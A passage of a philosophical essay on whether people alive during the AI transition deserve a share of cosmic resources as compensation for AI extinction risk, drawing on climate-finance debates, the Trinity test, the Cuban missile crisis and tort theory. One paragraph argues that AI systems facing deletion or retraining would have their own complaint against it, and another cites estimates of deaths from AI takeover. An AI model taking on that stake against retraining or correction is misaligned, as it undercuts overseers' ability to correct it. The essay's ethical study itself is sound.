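Economists have considered how living people could collect payment from people who don't exist yet. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) uses the example of two islands. Smog from Windward Island drifts onto Leeward Island, and the wind is so strong that the Leeward Islanders can't send anything back to pay for cleaner air. But the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, so they can cut the smog and reward themselves by keeping some of the gifts. If they keep only a few, both islands will be better off.

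People alive today also leave roads, cities and machines to later generations. Broome and Foley propose that they spend more on clean energy and less on these other things, so that their own standard of living doesn't fall. Later people would inherit fewer roads but a better climate, and would be better off overall. A World Climate Bank would sell very long-term bonds, which would raise interest rates and draw money away from ordinary investment. The bank would use the proceeds to pay for clean energy and compensate people who lost from the change. People today would be leaving fewer roads and machines to the future rather than literally borrowing from it, since future governments would repay future bondholders.

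This provides a way to pay the girl, but Broome and Foley don't think that living people have a right to it. They compare the arrangement to paying someone who harms you every day to stop, which leaves you both better off but doesn't remove the injustice. They support the payment only because decades of negotiations have convinced them that governments won't accept a sacrifice. The girl's claim, by contrast, is supposed to be a matter of right.

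Kelleher (2015), in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, argues that the non-identity problem undermines the economic case for the plan. That case depends on how much later people would pay for lower emissions, but a major change in energy policy changes who is born. The people who will exist if nothing changes would pay nothing for a policy under which they would never be born, while the people born under that policy would pay a great deal for it, so neither policy is better for everybody.

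Kelleher thinks the same problem gives living people another way to avoid a sacrifice. If they cut emissions and then compensate themselves by leaving less behind, they harm nobody. The people who would otherwise have been born never exist, so they are not worse off, and the people who are born instead have lives worth living.

Applied to the stars, this reasoning would let living people keep a tenth of them without harming anyone, but it would also let them keep 99%. Kelleher recognises this difficulty and answers that people have a duty to make the future go well, even if no particular person could complain when they fail. By Bostrom and colleagues' estimate, a tenth of the reachable stars could support about 10^34 human lives. On Kelleher's view, it could be wrong to give up that many future lives to meet an obligation that a tiny fraction of the Sun's light would satisfy.

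Maltais (2015), in *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation*, thinks passing on the cost of climate action would be much better than doing nothing, but compensating the living would cost more than supporters of the idea expect. People build most roads and hospitals for their own use, and later generations benefit only as a by-product, so building fewer of them would also hurt the living. Maltais imagines a smoker in a room full of people with asthma. If he quits, they gain enormously, but they can't pay him with their freedom from asthma attacks. If they have little else to offer, there may be no deal that leaves him as well off as before.

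Stars are much easier to hand over, because the living could allocate them to themselves without giving up any roads. That makes the compensation more practical but also more suspect. Maltais points out that the present generation can set the terms of climate finance only because it dominates future generations. He also quotes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who warns that a generation that wants to pass on its costs will be tempted by weak arguments for doing so. The living would be judging their own claim to the stars, and the people who stood to lose could not object.

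### A danger of the present's own making

Passing costs on to later generations isn't always unfair. Maltais describes an argument by Matthew Rendall that later people should pay for most climate action because they will probably be richer and will get most of the benefit. Gardiner opposes Broome and Foley's bank, but accepted in 2023 that later people could fairly bear some of the cost, provided principles of justice determined how much.

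These arguments are about sacrifices that living people make partly for the sake of later generations. For example, a miner gives up his job or a family pays more for petrol, and people a century from now have a better climate. The girl doesn't give up anything for later generations. Some of her contemporaries expose her to a risk, and paying her after the risk has passed doesn't protect anybody from it.

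What future generations owe also depends on who created the risk. People who inherit a problem can reasonably ask those who come later to share the cost of fixing it, but people who caused the problem can't. Much of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere comes from people who are now dead, so the living can say that they aren't responsible for part of the cost of dealing with it. They can't say the same about the risk from superintelligence, which comes mainly from decisions that living people are making.

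But some people alive today bear the risk without having helped to create it. Their complaint is against the contemporaries who did, who should compensate them before later generations are asked to. Broome and Foley draw a similar distinction among people alive now. They want most of the gains from climate action to go to the poor and to people who have emitted little, with only a small share for the rich and the big emitters. Dividing the stars equally among everyone now alive would ignore this distinction. The founders of the AI companies would receive as much as people who had no part in creating the danger, and later generations would be compensating the founders for a risk they had helped to create.

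The living would have a better claim if they gave something up to make the transition safer. Suppose the world agreed to delay superintelligence by ten years. About 600 million people would die in the meantime, including many whom an earlier launch might have saved, and everyone else would wait longer for better medicine and greater wealth. Later people would inherit a safer future because of this restraint, and it would seem unfair for them to keep all the benefits. Hart's principle would then apply much more naturally, and so would the arguments for sharing the cost of climate action. But the debt would be for waiting, so a generation that rushed would have a weaker claim on later people than one that waited, even though it had faced more danger.

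## Whether the argument singles out people alive now

If bearing a risk earns a claim, everyone who bore such a risk should have a claim. That group may be larger than the people alive during the AI transition, because a few people have gambled with strangers' lives before and probably will again. The danger may also fall unequally on those who bear it. Either would be a problem for anyone who wants to divide cosmic resources equally among the living.

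### The Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists at Berkeley were discussing nuclear weapons when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If each reaction set off more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Hans Bethe, who was there, told the story to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked through the problem and found such a fire "incredibly unlikely", which Emil Konopinski later confirmed with better calculations. Just before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

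The risk is usually given as three in a million, but it isn't clear that anyone ever calculated that figure. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton set it as a limit, and the project would go ahead only if the calculated risk was lower. According to Horgan, Compton calculated a risk of slightly less than one in three million. Jason Matheny, while directing the Georgetown research centre CSET, passed on a story that Fermi had put the chance as high as 10%, and said that the reassuring calculations came only after the test. Bethe's account contradicts this. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that when another physicist revived the three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

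Bethe was right about the physics, but in 1945 everyone else's safety depended on a secret calculation that no outsider could check. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, doubts that a few scientists from one country should have decided for all humanity whether their checking was good enough. He points to Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that released three times the predicted energy because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation should have been below 1%, and isn't sure that it was. If it was 1%, and such an error had one chance in a thousand of hiding a real danger, the risk to everyone was 1 in 100,000.

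The estimated chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere was smaller than most people's chance of dying on the roads in a year, so a rule that excuses very small risks would excuse the test. If only objective risks count, and not risks estimated from the evidence available at the time, then nobody had a claim, because the test could not in fact have ignited the atmosphere.

### The Cuban missile crisis

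The danger in October 1962 was much larger. After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the two countries came close to war for 13 days. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and one in two, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*. Some of his advisers were less worried. Nye (2012), in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*, describes a 1987 meeting with those still alive, where Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he had thought the chance of nuclear war might be one in 50. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had put it at about zero, and so had been willing to push the Soviets harder.

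Kennedy's figure was for war of any kind, which may explain part of the gap. But later evidence supports the higher estimates. The Soviet Union already had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and its commander there could have launched them without further codes from Moscow. The Americans had scheduled an air strike and an invasion for the third week. When McNamara learned in the 1990s that nuclear weapons had reached the island, he rated the risk much higher than he had at the time.

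Nobody knows how many people such a war would have killed. An imagined history of it in Sherwin's *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012) puts the dead at over 200 million in North America and two to four times as many in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. That is 600 million to a billion of the 3.1 billion people then alive, not counting Western Europe, Africa or the rest of Asia. Using the lower total, the average person's chance of dying was about 0.4% if McNamara's original estimate was right, and about 6% if Kennedy's lower figure was right and any war would have become nuclear.

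So the missile crisis threatened mass death rather than extinction. If the Trinity test had posed any danger, it would have been extinction. Ord thinks an all-out nuclear war might cause human extinction, because soot from burning cities could cool the planet and ruin harvests. But he means a war fought with large arsenals of advanced weapons, and in 1962 the Soviet Union had only about one nuclear weapon for every 17 American ones.

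The difference between extinction and mass death matters less for one person's claim than it may seem, because the girl would die either way. An AI disaster might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* contains a guess that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and extinction would be about 25% likely. On those figures, a 10% chance of takeover would mean a 5% chance that the girl dies and a 2.5% chance of human extinction. Her great-grandmother, who lived in what was then Soviet Azerbaijan, may have faced as large a risk of dying in a nuclear war in 1962.

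The great-grandmother had no more say in the matter than the girl has. About 34 million Americans had voted for Kennedy, roughly 1% of the world's population, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not come to power through a free election. Everyone born since has benefited because the two men avoided a war.

### What the dead could claim

Around 900 million people who lived through the Cuban missile crisis are still alive. A rule based on exposure to risk would have to compensate them twice, once for the crisis and once for AI. But most of those in danger in 1962, including the great-grandmother, are now dead.

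Death doesn't usually cancel a debt. If an employer owes a worker a month's wages when she dies, he has to pay her family. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can have rights, since they can't demand or waive anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a view on which they can't, but some duties to them survive. For example, one reason to keep a promise is that everyone has an interest in being able to trust promises, and that reason remains after the person who received the promise dies. For victims of past injustices, such a duty mainly requires living people to acknowledge publicly what happened, perhaps with a memorial. The great-grandmother might therefore have a claim to a monument, but a galaxy would not benefit her.

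Her descendants might want the galaxy, but they can't easily say that the missile crisis harmed them. Without it, people would have had children at slightly different times, and the girl would not exist. The philosopher George Sher found a way around this problem. If a government drives a family from their home and never compensates them, their children grow up poorer than they would have with compensation. The children can complain about the missing payment, even if they would never have been born without the expulsion. If nobody compensates them either, their own children can make the same complaint. Sher thinks these claims weaken over time, as people's circumstances come to depend more on what they and their parents have done.

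The missing payment for the missile crisis was probably small to begin with. By the logarithmic formula, a woman living on ten times the bare minimum would have needed about 16% more consumption to make up for a 6% risk, and about 1% more for a 0.4% risk. If the two governments had paid her, she would probably have spent most of the money before she died.

She couldn't have spent a share of the stars, so her family would have inherited it. But inheritance would divide the stars strangely. Everyone born since 1962 is descended from people who were alive then, so they would all inherit something unless their ancestors had given it away. A man whose four dead grandparents had no other grandchildren would inherit four shares. A woman whose four dead grandparents each had 16 grandchildren would inherit a quarter of a share. He would own 16 times as many stars as she would because he came from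 a smaller family.

Old claims can also lapse when circumstances change. In Jeremy Waldron's example, one group wrongly starts using another group's waterhole. Later, an ecological disaster makes water so scarce that justice requires the owners to share, and the intruders gain a right to use the waterhole. If he is right, both a 1962 claim to stars and the girl's claim could lapse once other people needed those resources. She might own a galaxy for millions of years before anyone reached it, and circumstances could change greatly in that time.

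Or perhaps nobody in 1962 had such a claim. If someone had proposed that November that the people then alive should together own half of whatever humanity might one day find in space, because they had just lived through a danger that others created, the proposal would have seemed absurd. Many people might have thought an apology was due, or even some money. Governments have since paid people who fell ill after nuclear tests, but none seems to have paid people for living through the missile crisis. Anyone who supports the girl's claim to a large share has to explain why it is less absurd than the 1962 proposal.

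### What might set AI apart

The risk from AI is certainly larger than the risk from the Trinity test. Estimates differ on whether it is larger than the risk during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. A larger risk is a reason for larger compensation, but it doesn't explain why the compensation should be a share of everything humanity will ever have.

The girl can blame the identifiable people who are choosing to build superintelligence, but her great-grandmother in Soviet Azerbaijan could have blamed Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were equally identifiable. Kennedy could say that he was protecting his citizens, while a company may just want profits. But that is a weak excuse for endangering the great-grandmother, since she was not one of the people he was protecting.

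The AI transition comes just before the stars come within reach, so people alive now could be compensated with cosmic resources, as people in 1962 could not. This timing makes compensation possible but doesn't strengthen anyone's claim to it. Suppose a factory burns two workers equally badly, one in a year when it is nearly bankrupt and the other in a year when it finds oil on its land. The second worker is more likely to be compensated, but she isn't entitled to more money.

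When people live could matter morally if they have a right to share in the gains from any venture that risks their lives. AI companies endanger people while building the machines that might reach the stars. The Cuban missile crisis produced little that anyone could divide, apart from the removal of missiles from Cuba, Turkey and Italy and an American promise not to invade Cuba. Someone who holds this view can therefore say that the girl is owed a share and her great-grandmother is not. But the view has the odd result that people are owed less when the venture that endangers them produces nothing. It also can't exclude people born later, who may be endangered by ventures that produce gains just as large.

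### The next generation's turn

Later generations will face dangers of their own. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, points out that if deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a child born today would have worse than even odds of avoiding a nuclear war in an 85-year life. The chance of a war in that time would be about 57%.

Settling space could protect people from some dangers but expose them to others. Ord, quoted in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, argues that if people settled 100 billion star systems, they would face as much risk in one century from any danger that nobody can defend against as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. One example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing this in a century, the chance that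 at least one would do so is nearly 10%.

Every generation that ran a serious risk could then make the girl's argument. If each takes a share *s* of what remains, the fraction left after *n* claims is (1 − *s*)^*n*.

| Share each generation takes | Left after 10 claims | Left after 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Less than one star out of 10^18 |

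When each takes half, the first generation gets 512 times as much as the tenth, although both may have run the same risk.

It is hard to see why people alive now should have the first claim to cosmic resources. If the earliest claim has priority, people who lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 come before them, and people who lived through 1945 come before both. If each of those two generations had taken half of what remained, only a quarter would be left for people alive now. Later people will exist only because the present generation survived, but this doesn't set the present generation apart, because they will also exist only because their ancestors survived 1962. Most people in either generation did nothing in particular to bring this about.

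John Rawls proposed a test for the related problem of how much each generation should save for the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people should choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, however far back, and all later ones to follow. This test counts against people alive now taking half the stars, because hardly any of them would want the survivors of the Trinity nuclear test and the survivors of the Cuban missile crisis to have each taken half.

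A rule that gave each generation only compensation would do better. Doubling everyone's present consumption would take so little of the Sun's output that a thousand generations could each claim as much from the Sun alone. Later generations might need much more, though, because the compensation is a multiple of what people already consume. A civilisation already using 1% of the reachable stars would need another 1% to double its consumption.

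Another possibility is to give an equal share to everyone who ever runs a comparable risk. If a thousand generations as large as today's faced one, each person would get about 120,000 stars instead of 120 million. Nobody can know the number of generations in advance, which is a reason to hand out the stars slowly. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues for leaving most of them unallocated at first, partly because people could correct mistakes between rounds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also suggests delaying widespread settlement of space, since the way people first divide its resources could shape the future for a very long time.

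The *AI 2040* supplement's idea of releasing equal portions in stages would partly achieve this. But each round releases the same total, however many people share it. If 8 trillion people were alive for the third round, each would get about a thousandth of what each person alive today had received in the first.

### Unequal danger among the living

Extinction would kill everyone alive, but younger people would generally lose more years of life. If nobody ever built superintelligence, the girl might live another 70 years and a man of 80 another nine, so with a 10% risk of extinction she would lose seven expected years and he would lose less than one. If 10^18 stars were divided among everyone alive in proportion to the years each person stands to lose, which average 40, she would get about 210 million stars and he would get about 27 million.

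The gap is even wider if the alternative is a slower and safer launch, because then only the girl has a claim. In the earlier example, waiting 19 months cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 3.4%. The girl would very probably live through the wait, so it would raise her chance of surviving the launch from 90% to nearly 97%. If the man has a 6% chance of dying each year, he has about a 9% chance of dying during the wait, and his chance of being alive after the launch would fall from 90% to about 88%. The hasty launch is better for him, provided that the new medicine reaches him in time.

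Dates of birth and death matter as well as ages. Suppose the transition lasts five years, with a 2% risk of extinction each year. A man who dies of a stroke a month before the transition ends has faced a total risk of more than 9%, while a baby born in that last month faces a risk of about 0.2%. Sharing the stars among everyone alive at the end of the transition would give the baby 120 million of them and the man none. At today's rates, about 300 million people would die during those five years and about 650 million would be born, so many people would be in similar positions.

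Exposure to the risk also doesn't distinguish people who raised it from people who lowered it. The founder of a reckless AI company, a researcher who spent ten years making AI safer and the girl may all face the same chance of dying. Giving the founder less or the researcher more requires a further premise, either that people should be penalized for the dangers they create or that good work deserves a reward, as in *AI 2040*'s plan to set aside a tenth for altruists.

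Some people will still want equal shares, for respectable reasons. Equal shares are simple, because nobody has to calculate how many years each person has left. One could also argue that everyone has the same authority over whether others may gamble with their life, so an old man's permission should count for as much as a child's. This fits the idea of paying people the price they could have charged. But the shares would then be equal because people have equal authority, regardless of how much danger each had faced. They would also go to everyone whose permission the companies needed when they began, including the man who later died of a stroke.

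### AI systems with interests of their own

Bostrom and colleagues' goal of universal benefit covers anyone the transition could harm, so it might include AI systems with interests of their own. But human extinction needn't harm them, and an AI that took over might do very well out of it. Other systems face different dangers, since a developer might delete them or retrain them until little of their character remained, even if the transition went perfectly for people. An AI that could lose something in this way would have a complaint about a risk it never accepted. That complaint would be separate from the girl's, and giving the AI stars might do nothing to answer it.

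Copying makes it hard to say how many claims there would be. If a company ran 82 billion copies of one system and each copy counted as a person, an equal share of 10^18 stars would fall from about 120 million to 11 million. In the discussion of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, one commenter warned that people could cheat in later rounds by cloning themselves, and the essay's writer suggested treating all the clones as one claimant. That would stop a company from multiplying its share by running more computers. But if each copy had a life of its own to lose, giving all 82 billion a single share would be very unfair to them.

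## Whether promising payment would permit more risk

Suppose governments accept the girl's claim and announce today that everyone who survives the AI transition will get a share of cosmic resources. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the announcement could still affect how dangerous the transition is. Companies might treat it as permission to take risks they would otherwise have no right to take. Even if it gave them no such right, it might make the risks easier to take by reducing criticism and easing their own guilt. It could also make companies more careful if they were the ones who had to pay.

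### Rights with a veto and rights with a price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes several ways the law can protect what belongs to someone. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing has to buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without asking if they pay a value set by a court or another public body. A house can have both kinds of protection. A neighbour has to persuade the owner to sell, but the government can take the house to build a road if it pays what officials think the house is worth.

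Liability rules exist partly because refusals can block things that would benefit everybody. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park on land belonging to 1,000 owners, who each value their plot at $8,000. The park is worth $10 million to the townspeople, and the land is worth $8 million to its owners. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, hoping to capture some of the difference, the town doesn't get the park. Accidents raise a similar problem, since a driver can't bargain in advance with every pedestrian he might hit.

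The best argument for letting an AI company pay people without asking their permission is that it would otherwise have to bargain with 8.2 billion of them. But Calabresi and Melamed explain why courts punish a thief as well as charging him the value of what he stole. He could have asked the owner, and if thieves could always pay afterwards, nobody would really have a right to refuse.

An AI company resembles the driver in that it can't get everyone's agreement, and the thief in that it knows in advance what it is going to do and whom it will endanger. Drivers endanger pedestrians under traffic laws that elected governments passed, and AI companies could wait for similar approval as a substitute for individual consent. If they promise people stars instead, they give them even less than a liability rule would, because the companies have set the compensation themselves.

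Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rights that the law won't let people sell. One reason for such a ban is that a sale can hurt outsiders. They suggest that the law might bar people from selling their right to clean air because future generations could inherit damage they can't reverse. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing at all. If that matters morally, taking the risk might be wrong even if all 8.2 billion living people agreed to it in exchange for cosmic resources.

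### Acts that payment doesn't excuse

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick asks why a society should forbid anything if wrongdoers could fully compensate their victims. One of his answers is that wrongdoers would then keep all the gains from the exchange. Another is that people would fear some wrongs even if they knew they would be compensated. In his example, a man who might have his arm broken would be afraid even if he were promised $500 more than full compensation, though he could sleep at night if the only risk were that somebody might take his car and pay for it. Nozick's explanation is that people fear particular parts of what may happen to them, whether or not they would be better off overall.

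If assault were legal as long as attackers compensated their victims, everyone else would be afraid too and would get nothing. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in forbidding such acts. The same reasoning applies to AI, since most Americans told pollsters they were worried that it could threaten human survival, and a promise of stars wouldn't stop them worrying. This reasoning protects the girl less directly, because she has never heard of AI and isn't afraid of it.

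Nozick adds that a system of crossing people's boundaries and paying them afterwards uses them as means, and that the payer may not have the money. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, finds Nozick's reasons for limiting such a system unconvincing. If the division of the gains is unfair, the wrongdoer can pay more. Someone who ends up no worse off by her own standards has arguably not been sacrificed for anybody. And if fear alone were enough reason to forbid something, the law would have to forbid walking past a stranger who has fallen down a well, because many of us would be afraid of dying there. That last reply works only against libertarians like Nozick, who don't think the law should force anyone to help.

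Sobel nevertheless rejects the system. He distinguishes letting a woman choose to sell something her plans depend on from letting other people force her to sell it. Suppose she says in advance that no payment would be enough, but later finds that she doesn't mind. If only her later contentment counts, the company was entitled to ignore her refusal.

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that natural rights theories in the tradition of John Locke can't find a sensible balance on pollution and risk. They seem to forbid ordinary pollution, yet may permit people to impose dangers that never cause damage. Railton objects to solving this problem with compensation, which he says is then "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". The person who pays has still overridden the other person's actual wishes and her authority to decide.

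Hayenhjelm describes a dining club whose members kept wrecking restaurants and paying for the damage. They treated compensation as a price of this kind. A company that ran a 5% risk of extinction with each new model, and gave everybody a few million more stars each time, would be doing much the same. After ten models, there would be about a 40% chance that humanity had gone extinct and nobody was alive to receive the stars.

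### Death and the missing creditor

Nozick considers three policies towards a risky act. Society could forbid it, or allow it on the condition that the person responsible pays either anyone who is harmed or everyone exposed to the risk. Nozick thinks death is the hardest case, because the dead can't enjoy a payment. He suggests that if nothing can compensate for death, the next best thing may be to pay everyone who faces the risk.

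He also describes how people could benefit while alive from a payment due after their death. Suppose an airline must pay $10 million to the estate of anyone its falling debris kills, and a farmer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that way. The farmer could sell the right to the money to a firm that buys many such rights. The firm might pay him nearly $1,000 now, and would collect the $10 million if debris killed him. This works because the firm and the airline would outlive him. Extinction would kill the staff of both, so nobody would pay him for the right to collect money after it.

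Sobel points out that if a rule allows an act only when the victims are compensated, it forbids the act when nobody can compensate them. If people had to be compensated for dying, that would settle the question for extinction. Paying everyone for the risk avoids this conclusion only by treating the risk, rather than death, as what needs compensation.

As with Hughes's chainsaw jugglers, the purpose of the danger also matters. Nozick notes that mining or running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as a compulsory game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers. Society allows the mines and trains but not the game, because only the mines and trains are valuable enough to justify the danger. Most people would still want to forbid the game if its organiser paid everyone he forced to play. Likewise, promising people stars doesn't make superintelligence any more worth the danger. The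 companies would still have to ask people to agree to the risk, though the promise might persuade them.

### How payment affects a developer's choice

A promise of payment can change what companies do even if it doesn't permit them to take more risk. Suppose a developer can build superintelligence quickly, with a 10% risk of extinction, or slowly, with a 1% risk. If everyone survives, the fast project is worth 100 to the developer and the slow one 88, perhaps because a rival takes some of the market. If everyone dies, both are worth nothing. The table shows what each project is worth on average under different promises.

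| What the developer owes if everyone survives | Fast project | Slow project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 87.1 | Fast |
| 1 for each percentage point of risk, from its own proceeds | 81 | 86.1 | Slow |
| Half its proceeds, whatever the risk | 45 | 43.6 | Fast |
| Nothing, because everyone is paid in unclaimed stars | 90 | 87.1 | Fast |

In this example, a fast project has a 90% chance of success and would earn the developer 100, while a slow one has a 99% chance and would earn 88. With no payment, the developer goes fast, because the expected return is 90 rather than about 87.1. If it owes 1 for each percentage point of risk when it succeeds, it keeps 90 from the fast project or 87 from the slow one. The expected returns are then 81 and about 86.1, so it goes slowly.

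Taking half of the developer's proceeds doesn't change which project it chooses, because that halves the value of both. An equal share of the gains might be fair to the girl, but it wouldn't make her any safer unless the developer also had to pay more for a greater risk. Compensating people with unclaimed stars doesn't affect the choice either, because the developer gives up nothing.

Even the payment that works in this example has a serious weakness, because it is due only if everyone survives. A developer running a 10% risk owes 10 and has a 90% chance of having to pay, while one running a 90% risk owes 90 and has a 10% chance of having to pay, so both pay 9 on average. For the average payment to rise in line with the risk, the first would have to owe 11.1 and the second 900, which is more than a project worth 100 could pay. A charge on survivors can therefore encourage a developer to choose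 a 1% risk over a 10% risk, but only a ban or payment in advance can stop one that is willing to run a 90% risk.

The charge also depends on someone's estimate of the risk. If the developer persuaded the assessors that its fast project carried a 3% risk when the true figure was 10%, that project would be worth 87.3 to it, and it would again choose to go fast. If the assessors made their estimate after a successful launch, everyone's survival would probably help the developer argue that the risk had been low.

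Promising people unclaimed stars may even increase the danger by giving developers a better answer to their critics. Some AI leaders already mention the danger and the rewards together. Elon Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that he saw about a 20% chance of annihilation and an 80% chance of a good outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the odds were good if people acted carefully, and that a much better world lay beyond the danger. These were predictions, not offers to pay people for the risk. But a leader who could also promise every child on Earth a galaxy would sound more generous without having made anything safer.

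### Late parents and a Swiss village

People sometimes feel freer to do something once they can pay for it. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. For four weeks, the economists counted the late parents. Then six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

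Over the next 12 weeks, the number of late parents at the six centres nearly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, while there was no such change at the other four. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have decided that they were paying for her time.

The parents may instead have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them, such as losing their child's place. A fine of $300 would also probably have brought them back on time. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes an attempt to repeat the study using written scenarios and people recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid tasks. Written scenarios are easy to vary, but the participants only imagine being late, so no real teacher has to stay and wait for them.

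A Swiss survey suggests that an offer of money can also change how people respond to a risk that others want to impose on them. In 1993, the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for a store of low- and medium-level nuclear waste. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the store, and 50.8% said yes (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, and support fell to 24.6%. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person. When they offered more to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

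Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced people's sense of civic duty. Some residents may instead have taken the offer as a sign that the store was dangerous, or refused it in the hope of a better offer. The economists looked for both effects and didn't think they explained the result. The survey was also hypothetical, and in 1994, after the developer had offered the village money, its voters approved the store. The wider canton rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002, so it was never built.

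Neither study comes close to showing how people would respond to a promise of galaxies. If both results applied, developers would take more risks and the public would become more hostile. The day-care result seems likelier to apply when the payment is too small to matter to the person causing the trouble. A developer who promised unclaimed stars would give up even less than a parent who paid 10 shekels.

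### Reasons to promise something

Charging people for risk can also stop them from doing things that would be good for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues warn of this in a footnote to their Risk Compensation Principle. If people have to pay for the dangers they create but get no credit for the wider benefits, they may have worse incentives than if they neither paid nor got credit.

Suppose a laboratory can develop a vaccine that would earn it 10 and be worth another 50 to the public, but the work exposes its neighbours to a risk that costs them 20. With no charges or credits, the laboratory goes ahead, which is the right result because the total gain is 40. If it has to pay the 20 and gets nothing for the 50, it would lose 10, so it gives up the project.

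The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the fast project would bring cures to the public sooner, and the developer received a credit of 6 for this if everyone survived. The fast project would then be worth 86.4 on average, slightly more than the slow one at 86.1. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the credit should be 6. On Bostrom's 2026 estimates of how many years of life superintelligence could add, the benefits might be enormous, but the credit should cover only what the public gains from going fast, because the slow project would bring the same cures later.

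Promising everyone a share might also make the race less dangerous, as the *AI 2040* team hopes, by giving people less reason to compete for position. Suppose two equally capable developers can each be careful or rush, and the risk of extinction is 1% if both are careful and 10% if either rushes. A developer that rushes against a careful rival is sure to win; otherwise each has an even chance. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, rushing against a careful rival is worth 90 on average, while being careful is worth only 49.5. If they agree instead that the winner will keep 54 and the loser will get 46, rushing against a careful rival is worth only 48.6, so neither has a reason to abandon caution. But a developer whose rival is already rushing still does better to rush, with 45 instead of 41.4, so sharing can sustain mutual caution but can't start it.

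Promising everyone stars could have a similar but weaker effect, because developers would have more to lose if the transition went badly. Suppose the single developer in the earlier example valued its own promised stars at 40. Its fast project would be worth 126 on average and its slow one 126.7, so it would choose the slow one even though it paid nobody. If it valued the stars at 20, it would still choose the fast one. People who already expect to be among the richest in history may not care much about a few more galaxies.

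### A debt and an offer

A court that first recognises the girl's claim after a successful transition can affect how the companies behaved during the transition only if they expected the judgment. In the example where the developer owes 1 for each percentage point of risk, it goes slowly only if it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that the debt will be collected. A company that expects to control the most powerful technology in the world may well think the chance is lower. Governments that want the debt to make companies careful therefore have to announce it in advance and be able to enforce it.

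But an advance announcement can sound like an offer to buy permission. Hayenhjelm thinks such an offer can tempt people to accept a risk they would otherwise have refused. There is nothing wrong with that if they can refuse the risk, but the girl has no way to refuse it.

Under other laws, people know in advance that they will owe compensation for harm, but this doesn't permit them to take more risk. A building firm, for example, must pay any worker who falls from its scaffolding, but it must still install guard rails, and an inspector can close the site before anyone gets hurt. Governments could treat AI companies the same way. They could announce that a company will owe more from its own proceeds the more danger it creates, and that they will stop it if the danger exceeds a fixed limit, however much it offers to pay.
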